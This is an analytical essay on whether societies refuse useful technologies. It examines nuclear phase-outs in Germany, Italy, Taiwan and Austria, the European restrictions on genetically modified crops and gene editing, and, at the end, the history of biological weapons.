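### Closures in Italy and Taiwan

Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Jeffrey Heninger's case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 per cent on each of three technical questions. None of them asked directly whether to close the reactors, but politicians took the result as an instruction to do so, and the last ones shut by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called the closures a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and began planning new reactors. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima meltdowns, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan.

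Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party came to power in 2016 promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025. It kept the promise mostly by letting 40-year operating licences run out, and the last reactor, at Maanshan, stopped on 17 May 2025.

### How Germany decided

Germany twice decided to phase out nuclear power, after reversing the first decision. Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens made that first decision. Although the Greens had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, the government bargained with the utilities instead of ordering them to close their plants. According to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021), the two sides agreed in 2000 to allow each reactor to generate a fixed amount of electricity, based on a life of 32 years, so the last one would close in about 2022. A 2002 law put the agreement into effect and banned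 new plants.

Angela Merkel, then leading the opposition, called the deal a "destruction of national property". In 2010, as chancellor, she extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and the other ten by fourteen. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and within four days her government had suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline. In June it proposed to close eight reactors for good and the remaining nine by 2022. More than 80 per cent of members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted in favour.

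The Fukushima accident and a state election explain why Merkel changed her mind in four days. Her party was fighting to keep Baden-Württemberg, a rich state it had governed for 58 years, and lost it to the Greens on 27 March. Clean Energy Wire points out that German opposition to nuclear power was much older than Fukushima, which explains why the exit was popular. In 1975, for instance, 28,000 protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl and stopped the reactor planned there.

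Merkel's government also asked two commissions for advice. The reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. The ethics commission nevertheless recommended closing them within a decade, partly because it doubted that anyone could weigh a possible catastrophe against ordinary costs. The government followed the ethics commission's advice. Ten years later, two ministers from a new coalition still gave safety and waste as the reasons for the phase-out in a statement from the economy ministry (BMWK, 2021).

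Germany's last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022. By then Russia had cut off most of its gas supply to Germany, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz kept the reactors running to make up for some of it, as World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany* notes. They closed on 15 April 2023, so the worst energy crisis in decades had delayed the phase-out by only fifteen weeks.

### What the closures cost

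*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) gives the best-known estimate. It covers the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. Coal also became cheaper, wind and solar grew, and other plants opened and closed, so simply comparing the years before and after would not isolate the effect of the reactor closures.

They therefore trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly observations of power plants. It predicted how hard each plant ran from demand, weather, fuel prices and the plant's own characteristics. They treated each cross-border connection as a plant too. They ran the model once with the closures as they happened and once as if the closed reactors had kept running at 80 per cent of capacity. The difference between the runs is their estimate of the closures'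 effect.

The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year, nearly a tenth of German output. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, gas about 8 and net imports about 10. Lignite (brown coal) presumably made up most of the rest. Germany was a net exporter throughout the period, so the "net imports" were mostly electricity it would otherwise have sold abroad.

Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year. About $1.6 billion was the extra cost of running more expensive plants, and $1.8 billion was climate damage from 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of the rest, $8.7 billion, was the value they put on 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They estimated the savings from lower accident risk and less waste at only $0.2 billion.

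The number of deaths is often repeated as if it were more certain than it is. The economists calculated it by combining each plant's reported emissions with earlier estimates of the harm those emissions do. They also tried a second method, which used readings from pollution monitors and counted only people who lived within 20 kilometres of a plant. This put the value of the deaths at $4.3 billion, or roughly 540 deaths a year at the same value per life. They prefer the higher figure because it includes more pollutants and allows for pollution that travels further, which seems reasonable, but the two results differ by a factor of two. With a much lower value per life, the total cost falls to $6.4 billion.

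The published version, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) adds that the study uses data up to 2019 and that the closures still mattered at the end of that period.

Fear of an accident could justify even the lower cost only for someone who dreads catastrophe far more than its average cost would suggest. In the working paper, the economists calculated that, at $12 billion a year, the phase-out would break even only if Germany had otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-sized disaster over 21 years. They cite an estimate that the world has a 50 per cent chance of one every 60 to 150 years, and Germany had under 4 per cent of the world's reactors. Even the pessimistic end of that range implies a chance of about 1 per cent for Germany over the 21 years.

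Germans seem to have been content with the phase-out, which 81 per cent supported in a 2015 survey. The utilities also owned coal plants, whose rising profits offset some of their losses. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Did coal replace the reactors?

Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call it misleading to say that the phase-out made Germany burn more coal, and they are right if one looks only at German output. Figures from Sauvons le Climat (2023), a French campaign group that favours nuclear power, show that nuclear output fell from 140 to 34 TWh between 2010 and 2022, but output from coal and lignite also fell, from 263 to 170 TWh, while wind and solar rose from 50 to 186 TWh.

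Jarvis and colleagues instead asked how much coal Germany would have burned if its reactors had stayed open. If wind and solar had grown just as fast, the missing 106 TWh of nuclear power could in principle have replaced more than half of the coal power that remained in 2022. Judging the harm done by a decision requires asking what would have happened otherwise, although Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) dismisses this kind of reasoning as "revisionist history".

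A better objection is that wind and solar would not have grown as fast without the phase-out. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* (2020) argues that the phase-out sped up investment in renewables and helped make them cheaper worldwide. There is some evidence for this, since Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent after the 2011 decision. When Jarvis and colleagues credited the phase-out with 30 TWh of extra renewable power by the end of the period, their estimate of its yearly cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. They did not try to value cheaper solar panels in other countries, which might be the larger benefit.

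Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, looked at a longer period. They compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mix of other European countries whose emissions had followed Germany's before 2011. Czechia made up about half of the mix and the Netherlands nearly a third. After 2011, Germany's emissions from fossil fuels were higher than the mix's, but the gap narrowed from 2017 and had nearly closed by 2021. They attribute the narrowing to the growth of renewables.

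These comparisons can't settle the matter, because Germany might have emitted less than the mix if it had kept its old reactors alongside its new wind farms. When Loiacono and colleagues checked their result with a related method, the only fuel with a clear increase was oil, which generated about 1 per cent of German electricity, so some of the gap probably had nothing to do with reactors. They also cite a study by Renuart and Li, which used similar methods on total emissions and found an effect that did not fade.

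Campaigners give higher estimates. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) blames the exit for 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 24,000 early deaths by March 2026. That is about 63 million tonnes a year, against 36 million in the economists' working paper. Reactor closures after the period covered by that paper's data explain some of the difference, but coal's share has also shrunk. A 2024 article by Jan Emblemsvåg goes further, claiming, according to a summary by Kogod School of Business, that Germany could have cut its emissions by a further 73 per cent for half the money. Such claims depend on what new reactors would have cost.

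### Why new reactors became expensive

American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, according to AI Impacts. Heninger mostly blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were half built. His colleague Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, attributes a tenfold increase to safety oversight.

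American costs soared, but regulation may not explain the whole rise. Manufacturers sold some of the early plants at a loss to win customers, so the starting point was artificially low. In 2020 a team led from MIT broke down the increase between 1976 and 1987 and found that more than half came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules were one of several causes of these indirect costs. Defenders of the regulatory explanation can reply that engineers and supervisors cost more because the rules kept changing, and that effect is hard to separate from the other causes in the accounts.

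France is a useful comparison because it had a single state utility, standard designs and a government determined to build, yet costs rose there too. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, put the cost of the first reactors in the main series, at Fessenheim, at about €1,070 per kilowatt and that of the reactors at Chooz, two decades later, at about €2,060, both in 2010 prices. This doubling under such favourable conditions suggests that reactors were getting harder to build for reasons other than public opposition, although the increase was far smaller than ninefold.

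In South Korea, by contrast, construction costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008, according to a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. AI Impacts puts Korean costs at a quarter of American ones. Jonathan Koomey and other critics objected that the Korean figures came from the industry without an outside audit, and that the study left out interest, a large expense when construction is slow. Even if the true fall was smaller, Korea's record makes it hard to argue that nuclear technology inevitably gets more expensive. Korea kept building similar reactors with the same firms, which France and America did not keep doing.

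Korzekwa argues that refusal itself raised the price, since builders who get few orders don't learn to build cheaply. The French reactor at Flamanville fits this. EDF, the state utility, began it in 2007 after a long gap, with a budget of €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied power in December 2024, by which time EDF put the cost at €13.2 billion.

Probably little of the American halt was a refusal. Electricity demand grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities had cancelled many orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By AI Impacts' own figures, nuclear power under looser rules would save the country $16 billion a year if it replaced coal, but almost nothing if it replaced natural gas. Americans did choose strict rules, and some campaigners hoped the rules would stop reactors altogether, but the efficiency reply explains most of what the utilities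 did.

Recent events support the same conclusion. One of the two reactors at Three Mile Island survived the accident and ran until 2019, when cheap gas made it unprofitable. There was no ban to overturn, and its owner now plans to reopen it because Microsoft has agreed to buy all the electricity, as C3 News Mag reports.

### Which countries have changed their minds?

Belgium has gone furthest in legally reversing its phase-out. A 2003 law required all seven of its reactors to close by 2025. Weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to keep the two newest running until 2035 for energy security, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out. Three more reactors still closed that year because their owner had long planned for it, bringing the total closed to five.

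Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and parliament set a deadline of 2010, but only two reactors closed for political reasons. Four more shut between 2015 and 2020, mainly because they were losing money. Parliament removed the cap of ten reactors from the start of 2024 and in 2025 approved state loans for about 5,000 megawatts of new reactors. Climate policy counted for more in Sweden than in Belgium. Sweden already had very clean electricity and expected to need much more of it to run steelworks and vehicles without fossil fuels.

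Switzerland never set a closing date for its nuclear plants. In 2017, 58 per cent of voters approved a law that bans new plants but lets existing ones run as long as they are safe. The government proposed lifting the ban in August 2025, citing security of electricity supply, especially in winter. Parliament must approve the change, and opponents can force a referendum on it.

In October 2025 the Italian government approved a bill that would allow nuclear power again, though later decrees would set much of the detail. The government wants to import less gas and meet its climate targets, but voters have already stopped such plans once.

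Four days before Taiwan's last reactor closed, the legislature voted to allow longer operating licences. In a referendum that August, about 74 per cent of those who voted wanted to restart the Maanshan plant, but the measure failed because the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. Taipower, the state utility, then judged a restart feasible, subject to inspections lasting up to two years. Taiwan has more reason than most to reconsider, because it imports nearly all its gas by sea, which a Chinese blockade could stop, and its chip factories and data centres need a great deal of power.

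Data centres played little part in the European reversals, most of which began in 2022 or soon after, before the AI boom had much effect on electricity planning. They matter more in the United States. Guerra and Khlaaf reported for the AI Now Institute in 2025 that AI companies were looking to nuclear power for 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028. The upper figure is about half the capacity of all American reactors, and nobody could build that much by then.

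The five countries have withdrawn or weakened their refusals of nuclear power in law, but none is yet building a new reactor. It will take years to find out whether anyone wants to pay for one.

Germans are also debating their phase-out again. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, has called it a mistake. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). But the companies that own the reactors have been dismantling them and have shown no wish to run them again. Some politicians prefer small factory-built reactors. In September, ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reported that specialists in the economy ministry apparently consider these not yet ready for the market. On 25 November,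 Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) carried another appeal from experts to bring nuclear power back, but no German reactor has reopened.

### Where the effort went

The displacement reply is strong in Italy's case, because Italy refused to have reactors at home but did not give up nuclear power. For decades the country has imported between an eighth and a sixth of its electricity, much of it from France and Switzerland, so Italians have kept using nuclear power from across the border. The utility Enel also bought large stakes in reactors in Slovakia and Spain.

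Austria built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from Zwentendorf. It generates most of its own electricity from hydropower and now imports some from countries with reactors. Taiwan turned mainly to gas and coal.

In Germany, coal and gas replaced much of the lost nuclear output at first, and wind and solar did so later. Since the last closures, Germany has imported more electricity than it exports. In 2024 the difference was roughly a twentieth of the electricity it used, and some of the imports came from French reactors. German factories at Gronau and Lingen still enrich uranium and make fuel for reactors abroad, because the phase-out law does not cover them.

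Wind turbines that replace reactors meet the same demand, but different firms build them by different methods. Ellul could fairly say that technique as a whole kept growing, but not that nuclear technology continued in another form.

Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, argues that American regulation slowed reactor design everywhere rather than moving research abroad, and that countries now building plants use types developed before 1970. This may be exaggerated, since modern versions differ a good deal from the originals and China has been building dozens of reactors. Still, no new industry emerged elsewhere to take over the design work that the Americans had stopped doing.

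### Austria and Germany by the five criteria

Zwentendorf would almost certainly have worked. Reactors of the same German series ran for decades, including one at Isar in Bavaria that operated until 2011. The plant would have supplied more than a tenth of Austria's electricity at the time, and the country had already paid to build it, so the benefit was unusually clear. Efficiency can't explain why Austria left a finished power station idle and then built another nearby. Party politics may have decided the first vote, but not the later unanimous ones.

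The Austrian ban, now 48 years old, has also outlasted an oil shock, the gas crisis of 2022 and several changes of government. Its one real weakness as a test case is displacement, because the coal plant and imports took the place of nuclear power. Plentiful hydropower made the refusal easier than it would have been for most countries, but it still contradicts the rule that people never forgo a usable device. It also counts against Ellul's expectation that development will resume in a field where it has been blocked.

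Germany gave up more, because its reactors worked well and the economists' estimates are good evidence that closing them left Germans worse off on average, in money and in health. Fear of accidents is a borderline case of an efficiency reason, but a calculation of costs and risks would have favoured keeping the plants open. The government went ahead with the phase-out after its own safety experts had reported favourably on the plants, and the public continued to support it while electricity prices rose.

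Germany's phase-out is too recent to show whether the refusal will last. The country has been without reactors only since April 2023, and Merkel's government had reversed the first phase-out before Fukushima. Closing the last reactors during an energy crisis was an impressive test, but a generation has not yet passed. Germany has banned new plants since 2002, though its utilities had stopped starting them twenty years earlier, partly because of cost. Dismantling the reactors makes the closures more durable than the law alone would, since a future government that changes its mind will have to order new ones at the prices of the time.

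## How far have genetically modified crops been refused?

Farmers in the European Union (EU) grow almost no genetically modified crops, but pigs and chickens there eat them every day. This is much like Italy's position on nuclear power, since it closed its reactors but still buys nuclear electricity from France.

To make a genetically modified crop, scientists insert a gene, usually from another species, into the plant's DNA. The maize MON810, developed by the American company Monsanto, carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The gene makes the plant produce a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stalks. Most other modified crops resist insects in this way or survive a weedkiller that the farmer can spray over the whole field.

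Gene editing usually alters a plant's existing DNA. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012 and cuts DNA at a chosen point, so that a gene changes or stops working when the cell repairs the cut. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* also covers methods that add DNA from a plant the crop could breed with. Many of the resulting changes could have arisen naturally, in which case a laboratory may be unable to tell whether the plant was edited.

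### How the European refusal works

The EU has never banned modified crops outright. A company applies for approval of each one, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and the member states vote. They seldom reach the required majority for or against approval, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, usually decides.

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998. In June 1999, five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had better rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed this "de facto moratorium", which ended in May 2004 when the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import. By then, food had to carry a label if any ingredient had more than 0.9 per cent modified content, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten modified feed were exempt.

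The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed applications, and that six member countries had banned approved crops without adequate risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops are safe. The EU accepted the decision and went on approving crops for import. The area European farmers planted with modified maize grew from roughly 60,000 hectares in 2006 to nearly 150,000 in 2013, still a tiny share of their land.

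In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries opted out completely, as did parts of Belgium and the United Kingdom. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero 2025), a US Department of Agriculture report on Spain, lists nine countries that did not opt out, including Spain, Sweden, Romania and Slovakia. At first a government only had to ask the seed company to exclude its territory, and had to justify a ban only if the company objected. No company objected, so presumably they did not expect to lose much business.

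MON810 is now the only modified crop that EU farmers may grow. Guerrero puts Spain's area in 2025 at almost 70,000 hectares, about 95 per cent of the EU total, and attributes the rest to Portugal. Inf'OGM (2024), a French watchdog critical of these crops, found Portugal's area close to zero a year earlier. The EU total has fallen by nearly half since 2016, when it was 136,338 hectares according to Inf'OGM.

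*AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*, published by AgriBusiness Global, reports that farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2025. Roughly one in every 3,000 of those hectares was in the EU. Inf'OGM reports that Brazil, the United States, Argentina and Canada had 85 per cent of the area in 2024. Most countries grow no modified crops, but many of them haven't refused the technology, because nobody there has seriously considered it.

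### What the animals eat

In the year to June 2025, the EU imported 14.5 million tonnes of soybeans and 20.1 million tonnes of soybean meal, mostly from the United States and Brazil (eFeedLink 2025). In the following season, up to mid-March 2026, the United States supplied about 47 per cent of the beans, according to the German oilseed growers' association (UFOP 2026).

These trade figures combine modified and ordinary soya. But the main growing countries plant modified varieties on roughly 90 per cent or more of the area of each major modified crop, according to *世界の遺伝子組換え農作物栽培状況（2025年）*, an overview from Japan's farm ministry. Most of the EU's imports must therefore be modified, even though some buyers pay extra for unmodified soya. The imported beans, excluding meal, took up nearly 5 million hectares abroad at a yield of about three tonnes a hectare. That is more than 60 times the area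 of modified crops in the EU.

The imports continue with official approval. On 29 June 2026 the Commission renewed its permission for a maize that tolerates two weedkillers, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1417* (2026).

Guerrero notes that most manufacturers of supermarket food in Spain removed modified ingredients to avoid having to label them. Europeans have kept modified crops out of most of their fields and off most ingredient lists, but they eat meat from animals fed those crops.

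### Would European farmers have gained?

The most cited evidence on benefits is *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), in which the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies. On average, modified crops raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent.

Most of the benefit came from insect resistance. Insect-resistant crops yielded 25 per cent more and needed 42 per cent less pesticide. Weedkiller-tolerant crops yielded 9 per cent more but did not clearly reduce pesticide use, though farmers spent less on it. The yield gain was 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, and the profit gain was 60 points higher. Poorer farmers often had worse pest control, so they had more to gain from insect-resistant crops.

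Many of the 147 studies did not report how precise their results were, which made it hard to give the more precise ones more weight. A more serious problem is that the first farmers to try new seed tend to be the better ones, who would probably have had good harvests anyway. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that American yields had grown faster since modified crops arrived. That year Edward Perry and colleagues reported that American growers of weedkiller-tolerant soya used 28 per cent more herbicide than other soya growers, while those with insect-resistant maize used 11 per cent less insecticide. Gains can also fade. A 2020 article by K. R. Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone reported that by 2018 Indian cotton farmers were spending more on insecticide than before they had Bt cotton, partly because a pest had become resistant.

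In a 2023 article, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender compared national yields before and after genetically modified seed became available, across crops and countries. Using national yields avoided the bias that arises when keener farmers are more likely to adopt the seed. They found that yields rose, especially in poor countries, and estimated that bans had limited the worldwide gain to a third of what it could have been.

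Spain is a better guide to what other Europeans gave up. Its farmers have been allowed to plant MON810 since 1998, but in 2022 they planted it on an area equal to only about a fifth of that under grain maize. Guerrero says they use it where the corn borer is a constant problem, mainly in the Ebro valley, and have no reason to buy it elsewhere. She also calls MON810 obsolete. An Irish farmer therefore loses almost nothing by going without it.

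Irish farmers may have lost more because some crops were never developed for them, though nobody knows what companies would have produced for European conditions. Guerrero reports that few organisations in Spain run field trials, because they see little chance of selling the results. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

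### Refusals in other countries

Brazil's refusal failed, and its failure clearly illustrates what Ellul called automatism. A court blocked weedkiller-tolerant soya in 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled seed from Argentina and planted it. The government legalised their harvest in 2003 and passed a permanent law in 2005. Brazil now grows 70 million hectares of modified crops, second only to the United States.

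India has refused a modified aubergine for longer. In February 2010 the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, overruled the regulator and stopped a Bt variety, citing public opposition and the lack of scientific agreement on its safety. Neighbouring Bangladesh let farmers plant the same kind of crop from 2014. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues tested it there in a randomised trial, published in 2021, so the results were not skewed by better farmers choosing better seed. Yields were more than 40 per cent higher, and farmers spent over a third less on pesticides. The Indian moratorium is still in place, though in 2019 officials found a farmer in Haryana growing Bt aubergine illegally.

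India's regulator cleared a genetically modified mustard in 2022, but two Supreme Court judges disagreed in July 2024 on whether the clearance was lawful, and the case went to a larger bench. The case still seems to be unresolved, which leaves cotton as the only modified crop that Indian farmers may legally grow.

Golden Rice is a test of whether people would accept a genetically modified crop designed to benefit those who eat it. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow it in 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for Bt aubergine, because it was not satisfied that the crops were safe. No court appears to have restored the permits since. Campaigners against the rice caused only part of the delay since its inventors announced it in 2000.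 The first version also had too little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less than ordinary rice.

Kenya banned imports of genetically modified food in 2012, after a French study linked modified maize to tumours in rats. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban stayed until October 2022, when a new government lifted it during the worst drought in 40 years. Opponents sued, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended the new policy until it could hear the case. The dispute seems to be continuing. A 2024 count by ISAAA, a group that promotes these crops, nevertheless lists Kenya as a new grower (quoted in Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*), probably because of its Bt cotton, which people don't eat.

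Peru and Mexico restrict the planting of genetically modified crops to protect the native varieties of maize and other crops that their farmers have bred over thousands of years. Peru adopted a ten-year moratorium in 2011 and has extended it to the end of 2035, but it imports modified maize and soya for feed.

Mexico tried to go further in 2023, when it banned modified maize in tortillas and planned to phase it out of animal feed. The United States challenged the measures under the two countries' trade agreement with Canada, and won in December 2024 because Mexico had not based them on a proper risk assessment. Mexico withdrew them within weeks. In March 2025 it wrote a ban on *planting* modified maize into its constitution, and the ban still stands.

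Mexico thus ended up with much the same arrangement as the EU, and trade helps explain both. An import ban hurts foreign farmers, whose governments can take the case to a trade panel, and it raises the price of feed for livestock farmers at home. A planting ban mainly hurts seed companies, which lose a market.

### The European law on gene editing

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing law on modified organisms also covered gene-edited ones. The Commission proposed lighter rules for edited plants in 2023, and the EU adopted them in June 2026 as Regulation 2026/1388.

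The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, the plants are exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms. Seed bags must carry a label, but food need not. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. These plants still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and member states may ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1. Organic farmers may not use either category.

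The limit on the number of changes ranges from 40 in soya to 120 in wheat, according to Meunier (2026) in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, a critical account published by Inf’OGM. Member states can't ban category 1 plants. The law also has no provision for gene-edited animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

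The member states' governments approved the text on 21 April 2026. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the EU, 2026). Austria objected that dropping the risk assessment breached the precautionary principle (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*).

On 17 June the European Parliament's president declared the text approved without amendments (Council of the EU's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026)). Food Ingredients First reports a vote of 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions. At second reading a text passes unless a majority of all members rejects or amends it, so these figures may be for a failed motion to reject it.

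The European Commission explains that the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and that edited plants remain under the old rules until then. Slovakia's government decided in September to challenge it in court (TASR's *PM Fico*). German organic plant breeders have filed a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia did not opt out in 2015, and its farmers grew MON810 until 2016, so opinion there has not simply softened with time.

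### Why did Europe refuse?

Consumer distrust was probably the most important cause, but Europeans did not object to modified food at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well. In March of that year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Modified American soya arrived that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with the ordinary crop. By 1999 the supermarkets were removing modified ingredients, and they withdrew the purée too.

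Campaigners made good use of the distrust. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher who signs as Charlie estimated that protests raised the chance of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. Nobody can check this personal judgement, but Charlie also notes that the campaigners had no accident with modified crops to point to, and that Green parties were in government in France and Germany. The US Department of Agriculture, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), accuses the campaigners of "consistent fear mongering". Some of their claims fit that description, but fear mongering doesn't explain why similar campaigns achieved much less in America.

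Shoppers also had little reason to defend the crops. Weedkiller tolerance saves a farmer time and money, but the person who buys the bread can't taste the difference and saves a few pennies at most. A shopper who gets no benefit will sensibly avoid even a small risk. The Philippine case suggests that a benefit to consumers may not be enough, although judges, not shoppers, made that decision.

Modified feed enters the EU freely while European farmers may not grow the same crops, so the rules seem a poor way to protect those farmers, which some Americans suspected was their purpose. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that the main EU farm lobby welcomed the gene-editing law. Protecting industry is a slightly more plausible motive. Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman argued in 2009 that European chemical companies had less reason than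 Monsanto to fight for crops that would reduce sales of their insecticides. Bayer, a German company, has since bought Monsanto, and AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) describes the new law as the model that Bayer and its rivals had long wanted.

The legal basis for the refusal was the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before they have proof of harm. Precaution can't fully explain the refusal, because the EU authorises imports of dozens of modified crops as safe to eat. Growing a crop carries separate risks, such as pollen drifting into a neighbour's field, but governments did not have to show any such risk to opt out of cultivation in 2015.

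### Is gene editing the same effort under another name?

A defender of Ellul could cite the 2026 law as a case of displacement. The same companies will sell patented gene-edited seed for some of the same purposes. Competitive pressure helped pass the law, since the Council's stated aims include less dependence on other countries and a level playing field for European producers (ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026)).

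Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), an essay by two legal scholars, even calls the change inevitable. Their best argument is that customs officers can't enforce a ban on edited imports if no test can distinguish an edit from a natural mutation. That is a weakness in any refusal of gene editing, but it did not determine the terms of this law. In 2024 the European Parliament wanted labels on edited food and no patents on the plants. After that year's elections, the newly elected Parliament dropped both demands, and Meunier reports that some amendments failed very narrowly.

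The exclusions from category 1 are the best evidence against displacement. Nearly all the modified crops planted worldwide tolerate weedkiller or resist insects, and the EU has kept both traits under the old rules. *Review 606*, from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified crops, acknowledges that the industry has not managed to loosen the restrictions on older modified crops. One right-wing group in the Parliament told its members to support gene editing while it "remain[ed] opposed" to genetic modification. Companies may well invest in edited plants once the law applies, but Europeans will still have refused the crops they objected to in the 1990s.

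### The crops by the five criteria

Spanish farmers grow modified crops, so other European farmers could certainly have grown them too. The crops on offer would have brought a modest benefit. Efficiency explains some of the refusal, since many farmers had no use for MON810 and supermarkets were protecting their sales, but it does not explain why governments banned the seed instead of leaving farmers to decide. The refusal has lasted 28 years, even though Europe lost a trade case and its main feed suppliers adopted these crops. The area planted in Europe has fallen by about half since 2013.

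The European refusal does worst on displacement, more because of imported animal feed than because of gene editing. Europe still uses the technology when it feeds modified soya to its animals, even though the imports did not replace a crop that its farmers gave up, since they grew little soya before modified varieties existed. Europeans have refused only to grow modified crops and to eat them directly. This refutes the rule that people never forgo a usable device, but the cheap feed also spared Europeans most of the cost of a full refusal.

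India's moratorium on genetically modified aubergine is a better test of whether people will give up a large benefit. The trial in Bangladesh shows that the crop works and what benefits Indian farmers are missing, and the minister's reasons for the moratorium had nothing to do with yields or cost. Indian growers have no imported substitute for the crop, and most still spray insecticide. The moratorium has lasted nearly 17 years, which is still short of a generation, and the illegal field in Haryana suggests that it could end as Brazil's did.

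## Have useful but dangerous lines of research been given up?

European governments refused genetically modified seed after companies had begun to sell it. Scientists and governments have also stopped work much earlier, while it was still in the laboratory or secret. These refusals could count heavily against Ellul, because they meant giving up knowledge or power that a rival might have used. But they are harder to check than a ban on a crop, because people can continue the work in secret.

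### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The government destroyed its stocks over the next three years and converted the factories. Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the two superpowers deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for inspecting sites. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, make, keep or transfer the weapons, but gives them no way to check on one another.

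At the end of 1971, as diplomats were finishing the treaty, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a large expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 establishments, some of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The expansion was meant to apply the new molecular genetics to weapons, the kind of combination of techniques that Ellul expected.

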